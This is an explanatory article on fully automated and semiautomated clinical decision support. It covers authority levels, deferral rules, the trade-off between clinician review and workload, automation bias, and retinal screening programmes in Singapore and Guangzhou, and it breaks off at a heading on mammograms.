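# Fully automated and semiautomated clinical decision support: effects on clinician workload and oversight

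## What do "fully automated" and "semiautomated" mean in clinical decision support?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific predictions, warnings or recommendations. For example, it might warn a doctor who has prescribed two drugs that interact, or mark a suspicious area on a mammogram for a radiologist. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace computer-based systems to the 1970s, when they took a lot of time to use, connected poorly with other systems and seldom got beyond academic projects. Today the software often runs inside the electronic health record, the computerised file on each patient, or the order-entry software clinicians use to prescribe drugs and request tests.

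In fully automated mode, a clinical decision support system produces its result without clinician input on the case. In semiautomated mode, a clinician must supply data, check or correct the system's work, or make a decision in some or all cases before the result is final. This takes time, but the clinician may catch a mistake or add information missing from the record.

In *Clinical considerations when applying machine learning to decision-support tasks versus automation*, Jamieson and Goldfarb use "automation" only when a machine completes a task on its own, and "decision support" when it helps a person who remains responsible. They discuss a small trial in which either a robot or a nurse took 42 older people through a 52-item questionnaire. The robot finished 92.8% of its interviews without assistance. If the robot takes the history entirely by itself, they would call that automation,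 but if a nurse then reads the answers and confirms or adds to them, it is decision support. A risk score that appears beside a patient's name is harder to classify, because the software computes it without help but the score is only advice. Under the definitions above, the score is fully automated, even though the doctor still makes the decision.

### Five steps, and who does each

A tool's work has five steps: collecting patient data, making a prediction, delivering the result, deciding what to do about it, and acting.

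The software parts that Sutton and colleagues describe cover the first three. A base holds the rules or trained model along with the available data, an inference engine applies them to the patient, and a communication mechanism (a website, an app, or a screen in the health record) shows the output. Some tools use if-then rules written by experts, while others use machine learning to find patterns in past cases. Either type can be fully automated or semiautomated, since a tool with a simple rule can require someone to fill in a long form and one with a complex model can run without manual input.

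Collecting data automatically is difficult. Sutton and colleagues describe a tool meant to ensure that patients were vaccinated after their spleen was removed, which raises the risk of infection. The alert depended on the record's problem list, but 71% of the patients whose record contained the word "splenectomy" did not have it on that list, so the alert could not trigger for them. The remedy was a second tool to get the operation onto the problem list.

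Engineers often divide such work using the four-stage model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can set the degree of automation separately at each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single rating of how automated a tool is leaves out most of the important detail. Collecting data corresponds to acquisition, predicting to analysis, and deciding and acting to the last two stages. The model has no separate stage for delivery, but it is worth treating as its own step in medicine because that is where software interrupts people.

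Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how it affects its users' mental workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself.

The model still guides clinical work. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a scoping review, applies it to comparing the drugs a patient takes at home with those the hospital has ordered. Gathering the medication history is acquisition, spotting discrepancies is analysis, and resolving them is decision selection. Updating the lists and telling the care team would be implementation. A hospital could automate the first two stages and leave a pharmacist to resolve the discrepancies.

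All four stages can also run without human involvement. *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Greenes, 2014) gives the implanted pacemaker as the most notable example, since it detects an abnormal rhythm and stimulates the heart on its own. A ventilator is a mixed case because it adjusts itself to hold a pressure level, but a clinician chooses the settings that guide it after looking at the device's data and the patient's blood gas results.

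### Needing input and needing approval

People who talk about a "human in the loop" often conflate whether the prediction needs input from the clinician with whether the result takes effect without the clinician's approval.

Suppose a hospital has software that estimates, once a day, the probability that a patient will develop sepsis, the life-threatening organ dysfunction that can follow an infection. The simplest version reads temperature, heart rate and laboratory results from the record and displays a score. It needs no input, and nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts. A second version makes the same prediction but also sends the laboratory an order for blood cultures whenever the score passes a threshold. That order is an autonomous decision because it takes effect without a clinician's approval of that case.

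The hospital could instead have a nurse enter whether the patient seems confused before the software computes a score. If a doctor then uses the score to decide what to do, the software needs a clinician's input and its output is advice. If the software places the order itself, it still needs the nurse's input, but no clinician approves the order. This last version is easy to overlook because the hospital could truthfully report that a nurse takes part in every case.

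Several recent frameworks separate capability, what a system can do, from authority, what it is allowed to do. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* allows for a highly capable system with little authority, because a clinician must approve each step before execution. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately how far a workflow can proceed without continuous input and who approves high-risk actions, because a single label hides the difference. The American Medical Association makes a similar distinction in its non-binding October 2026 guidance on agentic AI, meaning software that carries out several steps of a task by itself. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the association asks providers to identify what the AI does and then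 separately define what it may do and under whose oversight.

A tool that predicts without help but requires a doctor to sign its order is automatic in its prediction and semiautomated in its result, because the order is not final until the doctor approves it. A score that a doctor may read or ignore requires no approval, so it is final as soon as it appears.

### What a system can ask for

A semiautomated system can ask for data, a check, a correction, or a decision on a case that it leaves open.

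Requests for data come before the prediction. Sutton and colleagues describe a program that diagnoses peripheral nerve damage from 24 input fields of symptoms and test results, and was 93% accurate when its developers compared it with experts. They also list manual data entry among the reasons diagnostic tools have had less influence than other kinds of decision support. In the sepsis example, the nurse's entry about confusion responds to a request for data, which makes sense only if the record does not already hold the answer.

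With a check, the clinician confirms or rejects what the software has produced. The sepsis tool might show a doctor its warning and the readings behind it, and alert the rest of the team only if the doctor agrees. A correction goes further because the clinician changes the software's input or output. If a loose sensor recorded an absurd heart rate, for example, the doctor could delete it and the software would recalculate the score. Radiologists make similar corrections every day when they dictate reports. Jamieson and Goldfarb describe how speech-recognition software transcribes the dictation immediately, so the radiologist can confirm or modify the text without waiting for a typist.

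The system can also withhold its prediction and leave the case to the clinician, which researchers call deferral or selective prediction. The sepsis tool could issue results for patients with clearly high or clearly low scores and pass those in the middle to a doctor. A hospital in Heidelberg built an algorithm with a similar division of labour, after its staff found that one in five substitutions was wrong when they switched patients to drugs on the hospital's own list. According to Sutton and colleagues, the algorithm could handle 91.6% of 202 drug switches automatically and without error, leaving about 17 for a person. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same split as a general design, in which the algorithm acts autonomously on a subset of cases and supports the clinician on the others. One product can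 therefore be fully automated for some cases and semiautomated for others.

Some exchanges between clinician and computer don't fit these four headings. Greenes describes "critiquing" systems from the 1980s, for hypertension and anaesthesia, in which the doctor wrote a plan and the program then commented on it. These systems need no extra input because they work from what the doctor has already written. Some order-entry systems let a doctor override a warning only after giving a justification, which adds work after the advice has been given and doesn't improve the prediction.

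### From advice to delegated action

Liu and Liu (2026) distinguish five levels of software authority in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. At A0 the software only supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice on a decision. At A2 it can carry out an action once a human has confirmed it. A3 covers actions that people have delegated to the software within set bounds, and A4 is autonomous management that adapts as it goes. The level depends on whether the system has authority to execute an action and whether a human authorises that action in the particular case. How strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and whether its scope can adapt are further descriptions of the configuration that don't affect the level.

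Liu and Liu put most weight on two boundaries. One, which they call the action-enablement boundary, separates A1 from A2. Below it, the software gives advice that a clinician has to turn into an action. At A2, the software prepares something executable, such as a filled-in order, and holds it until a person gives explicit and informed authorisation for that case. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for the leaders of academic medical centres, mentions a product from the records company Epic that can query clinical data and pre-fill order sets. The product would count as A2 if a clinician had to release each order.

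The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3. Beyond this boundary, the system acts without anyone authorising the particular action at the time. A2 and A3 may differ by only a few words in the software's settings, but *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, points out that drafting an order set for approval and placing the order are not equivalent levels of agency. Clinicians seem to draw this line themselves. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from delegating parts of a workflow to it, although the briefing had not explicitly introduced that distinction.

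A likely example of A3 is UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025. The physician Rajiva Gupta writes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that UpDoc gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, within targets and limits that clinicians set, and may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. The clinician authorises the range rather than each dose.

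The level belongs to a pair of task and action within a workflow, and not to a product. One program can therefore hold A3 for ordering a blood test and A1 for recommending an antibiotic. Applied to the invented sepsis tool, the levels come out like this:

| Version of the sepsis tool | Clinician's part before the result is final | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a score beside the patient's name | None | Fully automated | A0 |
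| Recommends blood cultures from record data alone | None | Fully automated | A1 |
| Recommends blood cultures after a nurse's entry | Supplies data | Semiautomated | A1 |
| Prepares the order and waits for a signature | Checks and approves | Semiautomated | A2 |
| Places the order within preset limits | None | Fully automated | A3 |
| Places the order after a nurse's entry | Supplies data | Semiautomated | A3 |
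| Manages tests and treatment over days, adapting its plan | None | Fully automated | A4 |

A tool's mode does not determine its level. A tool with no input fields and a tool with 24 can both be A1, so the gradient indicates who holds authority but little about how much work a tool creates. Some designs are also hard to classify. If a tool sends an order unless a doctor objects within ten minutes, a person could have stopped the order but nobody has authorised it, so the wording of the delegation boundary would seem to make the tool A3.

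Liu and Liu pair the gradient with an "automation scope of practice", a record of what a system may do and under which conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses the same name for a procedure in which an institution divides the workflow into tasks and assigns each a tier. The tier depends on the task's risk and urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task relies on a physician's judgment of context. The institution then decides who may act on the output and who must supervise. Tier 0 in this procedure covers tasks that nobody may delegate, so the tier numbers do not correspond to A0 to A4.

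Liu and Liu propose the gradient in a viewpoint article. They state that their worked examples do not establish that any system is reliable or that delegated action is safe, and that others still need to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same tool. They do not treat A4 as a goal, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. The levels have no legal force, since regulators use their own categories.

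### Measuring accuracy

Three measures of accuracy recur in studies of these tools. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Suppose that the sepsis tool scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will develop sepsis, and that it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Among the other 950 it raises 95 false alarms. A doctor therefore faces 135 flags, of which 40 are correct, and the positive predictive value is about 30%. In an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same tool would produce 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, and the value would rise to 67%. The general formula is

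positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Anyone who quotes sensitivity and specificity alone has left out what the clinician experiences, which is how often a warning turns out to be right. Lowering the threshold for a flag finds more of the sick patients and adds false alarms.

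Semiautomated tools are harder to evaluate because there are two things to measure, the software alone and the clinician and software together. If a tool defers the hardest 100 of 1,000 patients to a doctor, its sensitivity on the remaining 900 will probably be higher than before, even though the algorithm is the same. A fair report gives the share of cases deferred and the accuracy over all 1,000.

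### Measuring workload and oversight

Researchers can measure workload by timing the work, counting the tasks (images read, alerts answered, fields filled in) or asking people how demanding they found it.

Jamieson and Goldfarb note that decision support can add work in two ways, because clinicians enter more data for the software to make predictions and spend mental effort interpreting its output. These two kinds of work grow at different rates. If a nurse's data entry takes 90 seconds per patient and a doctor's check of a flagged patient takes two minutes, data entry for the 1,000 patients above takes 25 hours, because it is done for every patient. Checking the 135 flags takes four and a half hours, with a little over three of those hours spent on false alarms. A more specific algorithm would reduce the checking but not the data entry. Measuring only total time can also miss a shift of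 work from one profession to another, here from doctors to nurses.

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to determine how much each counts toward an overall score from 0 to 100, but many researchers skip this step and average the ratings. The index can detect strain that measuring time misses, such as when a tool removes the easy cases and leaves a clinician with only hard ones. But it measures how demanding one task felt, and clinicians do many tasks in a day. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, a simulation study of a tool that predicts bloodstream infection, cites an estimate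 of about 100 decisions in every morning round in intensive care. A two-minute request that seems light in a laboratory may not seem light during such a round.

Oversight means that someone with the authority to correct or stop a system can see what it does and has the time and information to judge it. In case-level review, a clinician examines each result. Auditing many results afterwards takes less work per case but comes too late for a patient already harmed by a wrong result. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review stays meaningful. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* favours placing human review before irreversible or high-consequence actions, rather than adding a nominal sign-off at the end.

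Reviewers can catch errors only in the cases they see. A doctor who examines all 135 flags from the sepsis tool has a chance to reject the 95 false alarms and so avoid commission errors, which happen when someone acts on wrong advice. The 10 patients the tool missed are not on that doctor's list. Even a perfect review of every flag leaves those omission errors uncorrected unless someone also checks unflagged patients.

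## When is it worth asking the clinician?

A clinician who reviews a tool's results will correct some errors, but she will also introduce others by rejecting results that were right.

Let E be the number of wrong outputs and C the number of right ones, and assume for simplicity that every output is a yes or a no. If the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones, then

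errors left = E(1 − d) + Cf.

Clinician review reduces total errors only when it removes more errors (Ed) than it adds (Cf). A decent tool is right far more often than it is wrong, so wrongly changing even a small share of its correct outputs (f) can cancel out the benefit of correcting a good share of its errors (d).

A hypothetical tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. The reviewing clinician wrongly overturns 2% of the 920 right outputs, which adds about 18 errors. If she catches half of the tool's errors, 40 remain and the total falls to 58. If she catches only 20%, 64 remain and the total is 82, which is worse than no review. Review reduces errors only if d, the share of the tool's errors she catches, is above 0.02 × 920 / 80, or 23%. Researchers can measure d by showing clinicians a mix of right and wrong outputs, and the case for review depends largely on the result.

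The break-even catch rate rises as the software improves. With f still at 2%, a reviewer must catch 48% of the errors if the tool makes 40, and 98% if it makes 20. A useful reviewer can therefore start to do more harm than good when the software improves, even if she works the same way as before.

The formula also counts all errors as equally bad, but clinicians don't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Judging by their choices, the radiologists typically considered a false positive half as bad as a false negative. If all of the invented tool's errors were false negatives and all of the reviewer's were false positives, that weighting would halve the break-even to 11.5%.

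### Asking about only some cases

Many tools produce a probability with each result, so they can rank their cases by certainty. Suppose the 200 least certain of the 1,000 cases contain 50 of the tool's 80 errors. The tool defers those 200 to a clinician and keeps its own results for the other 800, which leaves 30 errors. If she gets 15% of her cases wrong, that adds 30 errors, for a total of 60. At three minutes a case, her review takes 10 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000 cases.

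| Arrangement (invented figures) | Errors left | Clinician's hours |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 0 |
| Review of all 1,000 cases, d = 50% | 58 | 50 |
| Review of all 1,000 cases, d = 20% | 82 | 50 |
| Clinician decides the 200 least certain cases | 60 | 10 |

Deferral avoids 20 errors and takes half an hour of work for each error avoided. Reviewing everything instead, even with the better reviewer, takes 40 more hours and avoids fewer than two additional errors.

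This works only if the tool is wrong more often on the cases it is uncertain about. If it had picked the 200 cases at random, it would have made about 16 errors on them, and replacing those with the clinician's 30 would have brought the total to 94. She reduces errors on the uncertain cases, where the software is wrong a quarter of the time, but would add errors on the confident ones, where it is wrong less than 4% of the time.

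*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in retinal photographs that several doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from high blood sugar. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%. Having an algorithm grade every photograph lowered it to about 4%, and dividing the photographs between the algorithm and doctors lowered it to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so a doctor's opinion could not have helped there. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining photographs, which could then have several opinions each.

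Raghu and colleagues give each case a triage score, the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's, and assign the cases with the highest scores to the algorithm. Their estimate of the doctors' error depends on how much effort each remaining case would receive, so automating more cases also changes the doctors' expected error on the rest. Even a hospital that considers an algorithm's error much worse than a doctor's has reason to automate the photographs on which the algorithm makes no errors, if it can identify them in advance.

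### The rule for deferral

Asking the clinician is generally worthwhile when the expected harm avoided outweighs the burden of asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats that burden as a consultation fee and compares it with the expected reduction in loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the case in which asking is free and every error counts the same. The system should then defer whenever the probability of its own most likely answer is no higher than the clinician's probability of being right on that case. With a cost of asking c, the rule becomes

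defer when (clinician's probability of being right) − (software's probability of being right) > c.

Here c is measured in errors. If a hospital would spend an hour of a clinician's time to avoid one error, c is 0.05 for a three-minute question. The clinician should be asked about a case on which the software is 75% likely to be right and the clinician 85%, because the gain of 0.10 is greater than c. If the software is 82% likely to be right, the gain is only 0.03, which is less than c.

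An older version of the rule, from work in the 1970s, sets a constant penalty, c, for withholding a prediction, so the software answers only when it is at least 1 − c confident. This is easier to apply but doesn't account for how well the clinician handles the cases she receives. Other methods cap the share of cases that the software may withhold. Such a quota makes staffing predictable, but the software may refer cases needlessly to fill it or fail to refer cases that needed a clinician. A penalty for each referral lets the number of referrals adjust without a quota. In a non-medical forecasting test in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026), the algorithm consulted experts less as the penalty rose. At a high penalty, its total loss equalled that of never consulting them, which was less than half the loss from always consulting them.

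In a hospital, c has to cover delay as well as the clinician's time. An answer that arrives after four hours is of little use if the patient needed treatment within one. Some requests also get no answer, and the designer has to decide what the tool does then. Suppose the clinician in the invented example ignores 60 of the 200 requests and the tool falls back on its own predictions. If those 60 are typical of the 200, the tool gets 15 of them wrong where she would have got 9 wrong, and the total number of errors rises from 60 to 66. If the tool instead waits for her, those 60 patients have no result.

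### How algorithms learn when to defer

An algorithm has to learn from past cases how likely the clinician is to be right on a new one. For each past case, the training data need to include the patient's data, the correct answer and the clinician's decision.

The simplest method trains one model to make the diagnosis and another to predict whether the clinician will get it right, then gives the case to the clinician if the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model never learns to specialise. They construct an artificial example with two groups of cases, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained alone, the model fits one line to both groups and fails to separate the classes in either. It would do better to defer the whole larger group to the expert and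 fit its line only to the smaller one.

Their own method trains both parts together by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. The algorithm spreads its probability over the diagnoses and this extra answer, and training minimises

loss = −log(probability of the correct diagnosis) − m × log(probability of "defer"),

where m is 1 if the clinician was right on that case and 0 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, the second term disappears and the algorithm can reduce its loss only by getting the diagnosis right itself. When she was right, it gains from either answer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, for an unrestricted model, minimising this loss on average over all cases leads to the optimal rule. A further setting reduces the weight of cases the clinician gets right, so that the algorithm concentrates on the ones she gets wrong.

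The proof doesn't establish that a hospital will have the data. Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on chest X-rays with synthetic experts, not radiologists. Google DeepMind (2023) likewise called the medical setting hypothetical when it presented CoDoC, its system for deciding when predictive AI should defer to a clinician. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that training a deferral algorithm takes many expert answers, which conflicts with the aim of consulting experts less often, and proposes methods that query fewer experts. The data get sparser after deployment because the tool receives a clinician's answers only on the cases it sends her, and those answers give little information about how she would have done on the rest.

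### What the clinician can add

The best reason to ask is that the clinician has information the software lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI based its predictions on the X-ray image alone. Radiologists sometimes received the patient's history too, including the treating doctor's reason for ordering the image, vital signs and laboratory results. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

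A radiologist's reading is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide whether each patient has airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, when a radiologist's reading costs $10 a patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases. The arrangement with the fewest costly errors would save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read everything. Even if a miss costs $10,000, 21% of cases would still go to the AI with a reader who combined all the evidence correctly, because that reader would reach the same decision.

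A missed pneumonia surely costs more than $100, so the upper end of that range applies to most hospitals. The exact percentages are less dependable. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists. They also considered one condition at a time.

### Ambiguity, stakes and workload

A deferral rule needs probabilities, and some clinical questions don't have them. *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* (Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A test that is right 90% of the time leaves uncertainty, but software can use that 90% in a calculation. Information is ambiguous when nobody can attach a probability to it, as with atypical symptoms or a scan that two doctors interpret differently. Preferences can be ambiguous too.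 Before an operation, a patient may have to weigh 24 hours of nausea against a one in 100,000 risk that the drug to prevent it causes a fatal heart rhythm.

A tool that defers to the clinician only when its own score is uncertain can miss ambiguous cases. If the record lacks a fact that would lower the tool's confidence, the tool can report 95% confidence and not refer the case to the clinician.

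Kappen and colleagues would base the level of automation on the decision's ambiguity, its stakes and the clinician's workload at that moment. When ambiguity and stakes are both low, they would automate the decision fully if possible. When both are high, the physician should decide, with the software helping to gather information and reason about it. When ambiguity is low but the stakes are high, the software could make most of the decisions while physicians monitor it. They are wary of this arrangement because physicians may refuse it, and because monitoring can erode physicians' skills and their grasp of what is going on.

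Workload matters most when a decision is ambiguous and the stakes are low. A physician with nothing else to do should make the decision herself, but in the middle of an operation she won't give it much attention, and a standard recommendation from the software may serve the patient better. In the deferral rule, c goes up when she is busy.

For example, in the group's own trials on nausea and vomiting after surgery, anaesthetists had to choose preventive drugs while looking after a patient in the operating theatre. Showing them a predicted risk helped less than giving them a treatment recommendation that they only had to confirm. Even so, they did not follow the recommendation for 34% of patients, and the effect on patients was modest. Kappen and colleagues can't tell whether the anaesthetists had good reasons in those cases or lacked the information to judge the advice. They suggest that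 a future tool could estimate how busy the anaesthetist is, wait for a quiet moment to give advice, and take on more of the decision when the workload gets too high.

The framework is an argument illustrated by one clinical problem, so it shouldn't be used alone to choose a level of automation. Kappen and colleagues say that ambiguity and stakes indicate the risks of automating, and that someone still has to decide whether to accept them. Jamieson and Goldfarb reach a compatible view from economics. They expect automation where human prediction takes time and effort, where people can decide long in advance how to act on each prediction, and where clinicians' workflow would hardly have to change.

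### When reviewers don't judge independently

The calculations so far treat the clinician's accuracy as fixed, regardless of the software. This is their assumption most likely to fail. Studies of deferral often make it too, because researchers collect decisions from clinicians and the AI separately, then calculate what a combination would have achieved.

In the review formula, d and f depend on each other. A reviewer who ignored the software and was wrong on 15% of all cases would have a d of 85% and an f of 15%, and would leave 150 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who accepted every output would have a d and an f of zero. The favourable example, with a d of 50% and an f of 2%, requires a reviewer who usually accepts the output but knows when to doubt it. If that reviewer starts to trust the software more, f falls, which looks like an improvement, but d may fall faster.

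Clinicians and software can also make the same mistakes because they use the same evidence. In the radiology experiment, the radiologists' judgments and the AI predictions were highly correlated because both were based on the same X-ray. Yet the radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence, while giving it too little weight overall. A faint shadow that partly convinces a radiologist can also produce an intermediate AI score, which she may then take as confirmation. In 22.5% of assessments, the prediction alone pointed in one direction, but the information it added to the radiologist's own reading pointed in the other. AI assistance made those assessments worse on average.

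AI assistance helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. A deferral tool sends the clinician the uncertain cases, so it may be better to send them without the AI's prediction. In the best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues calculated, most cases that involve a radiologist go to one who doesn't see the prediction.

Hiding the prediction doesn't make the clinician's judgment fully independent, because the clinician still knows that the software has passed the case on. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians were more likely to fail to give needed treatment when they knew an AI had abstained than when no AI was involved.

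It isn't clear how much of this carries over to other tasks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar experiment on online fact-checking. Automating the confident cases and delegating the uncertain ones again worked best, but showing people the AI's assessment of the delegated cases made almost no difference. Participants put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, though the effect on their accuracy was small. The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the researchers estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy still sent a substantial but much smaller share of cases to people, and it was barely more accurate than full automation. Fact-checkers judging public statements have no equivalent of the patient's history, so this result probably understates what a clinician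 adds.

### Feedback that the software has already influenced

Developers often want to retrain a tool on clinicians' responses to it. In an example from Kappen and colleagues, a physician declines a recommended drug because the patient has several other illnesses. After enough such replies, the tool might learn to recognise patients whom physicians consider too fragile for the drug. The replies would give the tool knowledge missing from the record.

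But the physician replied after seeing the recommendation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a model's training or validation data depend on decisions that people based on its earlier predictions. If a reviewer catches 20% of the invented tool's errors, she approves the other 64 wrong outputs and they go into the record. She disagrees with the tool on only 34 cases, 16 where it was wrong and 18 where it was right. A hospital that scored the tool against her decisions would find it about 97% accurate, when it is 92% accurate. Retraining the tool on those decisions would also teach it to repeat the 64 errors.

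Patient outcomes can mislead in the opposite direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted. A high-risk prediction leads to a follow-up visit, the visit prevents the readmission, and the prediction then looks like a false alarm.

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that biased predictions could enter future training data, and noted that nobody had yet observed such a feedback loop in healthcare. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a later study of repeated model updates that used MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. False positives could increase even while the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, looked stable. Retraining on the full history performed better than updating on recent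 data alone, perhaps because the older records come from before the tool had much influence.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses such loops in general and gives a central role to stable signals, meaning any parts of the target that the model does not influence. In medicine, a biopsy result might come close, but it exists only for patients whom somebody chose to test. The other candidate is a diagnosis by a clinician who hasn't seen the tool's output. Deferral produces some such diagnoses if the tool hides its score, but only for cases where its confidence is low. To check the confident cases, a hospital would need someone to read a random sample of them blind. For the invented tool, a sample of 100 of the 800 confident cases would take five hours to read and contain about four errors.

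## How much reading work does each mode save in screening?

Screening programmes give the same test to large numbers of people, most of them healthy, and someone has to look at every image. Reading work is therefore easy to count, and researchers can compare human reading with semiautomated and fully automated reading. Most comparisons use mammograms or retinal photographs of people with diabetes.

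### Retinal photographs in Singapore

Singapore's national programme began screening for diabetic retinopathy in 2010. A nurse photographs the patient's retinas at a neighbourhood clinic and sends the images to a central reading centre. Before the programme used AI, a primary grader looked at every patient's images and passed those with signs of disease to a more skilled secondary grader to confirm. Both graders are trained technicians, who cost less than ophthalmologists.

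In *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) modelled two alternatives to human grading for 39,006 patients screened in Singapore's programme in 2015. In the semiautomated version, software replaces the primary grader and a human checks only the patients it flags. In the fully automated version, no human grades any images. Human grading cost US$77 per patient per year, while full automation would have cost $66 and the semiautomated version $62. By 2050, when Singapore expects to have a million people with diabetes, the semiautomated version's saving of $15 per patient would total about $15 million a year.

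Paying a human to check the software makes screening cheaper, according to *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* (Ta, Goh and colleagues, 2022). The software produced more false positives when it worked alone. Each one sends a healthy person to an ophthalmologist, and those consultations cost more in total than the graders who could have prevented them.

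Suppose, with invented prices, that software flags 160 of 1,000 patients and half of the flags are wrong. At $5 a check, a grader's review costs $800. If she clears 60 of the 80 false alarms and a consultation costs $100, the programme avoids $6,000 in consultations. Her review pays for itself when

share of flags she clears × price of a consultation > price of a check.

With these prices, she needs to clear more than one flag in 20.

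The Singapore model's inputs were the prevalence of retinopathy, the costs of screening and consultation, and sensitivity and specificity. By the reasoning above, the choice between the two AI versions depends mainly on specificity and on how much a consultation costs compared with a grader's check. The software's sensitivity matters less because no human reviews the patients it passes in either version. A grader who wrongly clears a patient with retinopathy also saves the cost of a consultation, so comparing costs alone can overstate how useful graders are.

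The ranking could change as software improves. Ta and colleagues note that they used the false-positive rate known in 2020. If a later version flagged 85 patients in the invented example, only 5 of them wrongly, a grader who cleared all 5 would save barely enough on consultations to cover her cost. Higher pay for graders or cheaper consultations would also favour full automation.

Singapore chose the semiautomated version partly because of this analysis. After field trials that began in 2018, the programme extended the software, SELENA+, to all 23 public polyclinics in January 2022. The software does all of the primary grading, and secondary graders check every patient it flags. Care providers receive nearly all reports within 30 minutes, so the human check causes little delay. Ta's team describes the system as insiders, since several members worked for the national health technology agency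 that put it in place.

### Graders' hours

In *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) studied a similar division of labour in Guangzhou. They ran software on 88,363 photographs from government employees' yearly health checks. Human graders then looked at every photograph it flagged and all the others of the same patient. They graded 8,975 photographs in 55 hours, compared with an estimated 543 hours to grade everything by hand, so the software saved about 90% of the human work. Wang and colleagues report a smaller time saving, 75.6%, because they also count the 84.8 hours that the computer ran.

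A programme that screens only people with diabetes would probably save less, because the software would flag a larger share of the photographs for checking. Only 12% of the participants in this study had diabetes when it began, and the software flagged 1.4% of the photographs. The cost comparison, $1,544 against $15,202, covers only the graders' pay and leaves out the software.

The software's accuracy is uncertain too. On an earlier set of photographs, graders checked the flagged patients and a random sample of about 5% of the photographs that the software had passed. They found 191 correct flags and 7 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 97%. But each miss in the 5% sample represents about 20 in the full set, so the true sensitivity could be much lower, depending on how many of the seven misses came from that sample.

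Singapore's hospitals use the same arrangement to find inpatients likely to be readmitted several times in the next year. According to Ta and colleagues, a model selects 10% to 15% of new inpatients each day, and nurses and other staff decide whom to invite into a home-support programme. Hospital staff estimate that, without the model, the nurses responsible would spend about half of every day looking for these patients. The designers set the positive predictive value at 70%, accepting more false alarms, because missing a patient who keeps returning to hospital is expensive.

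### Giving most mammograms one reader

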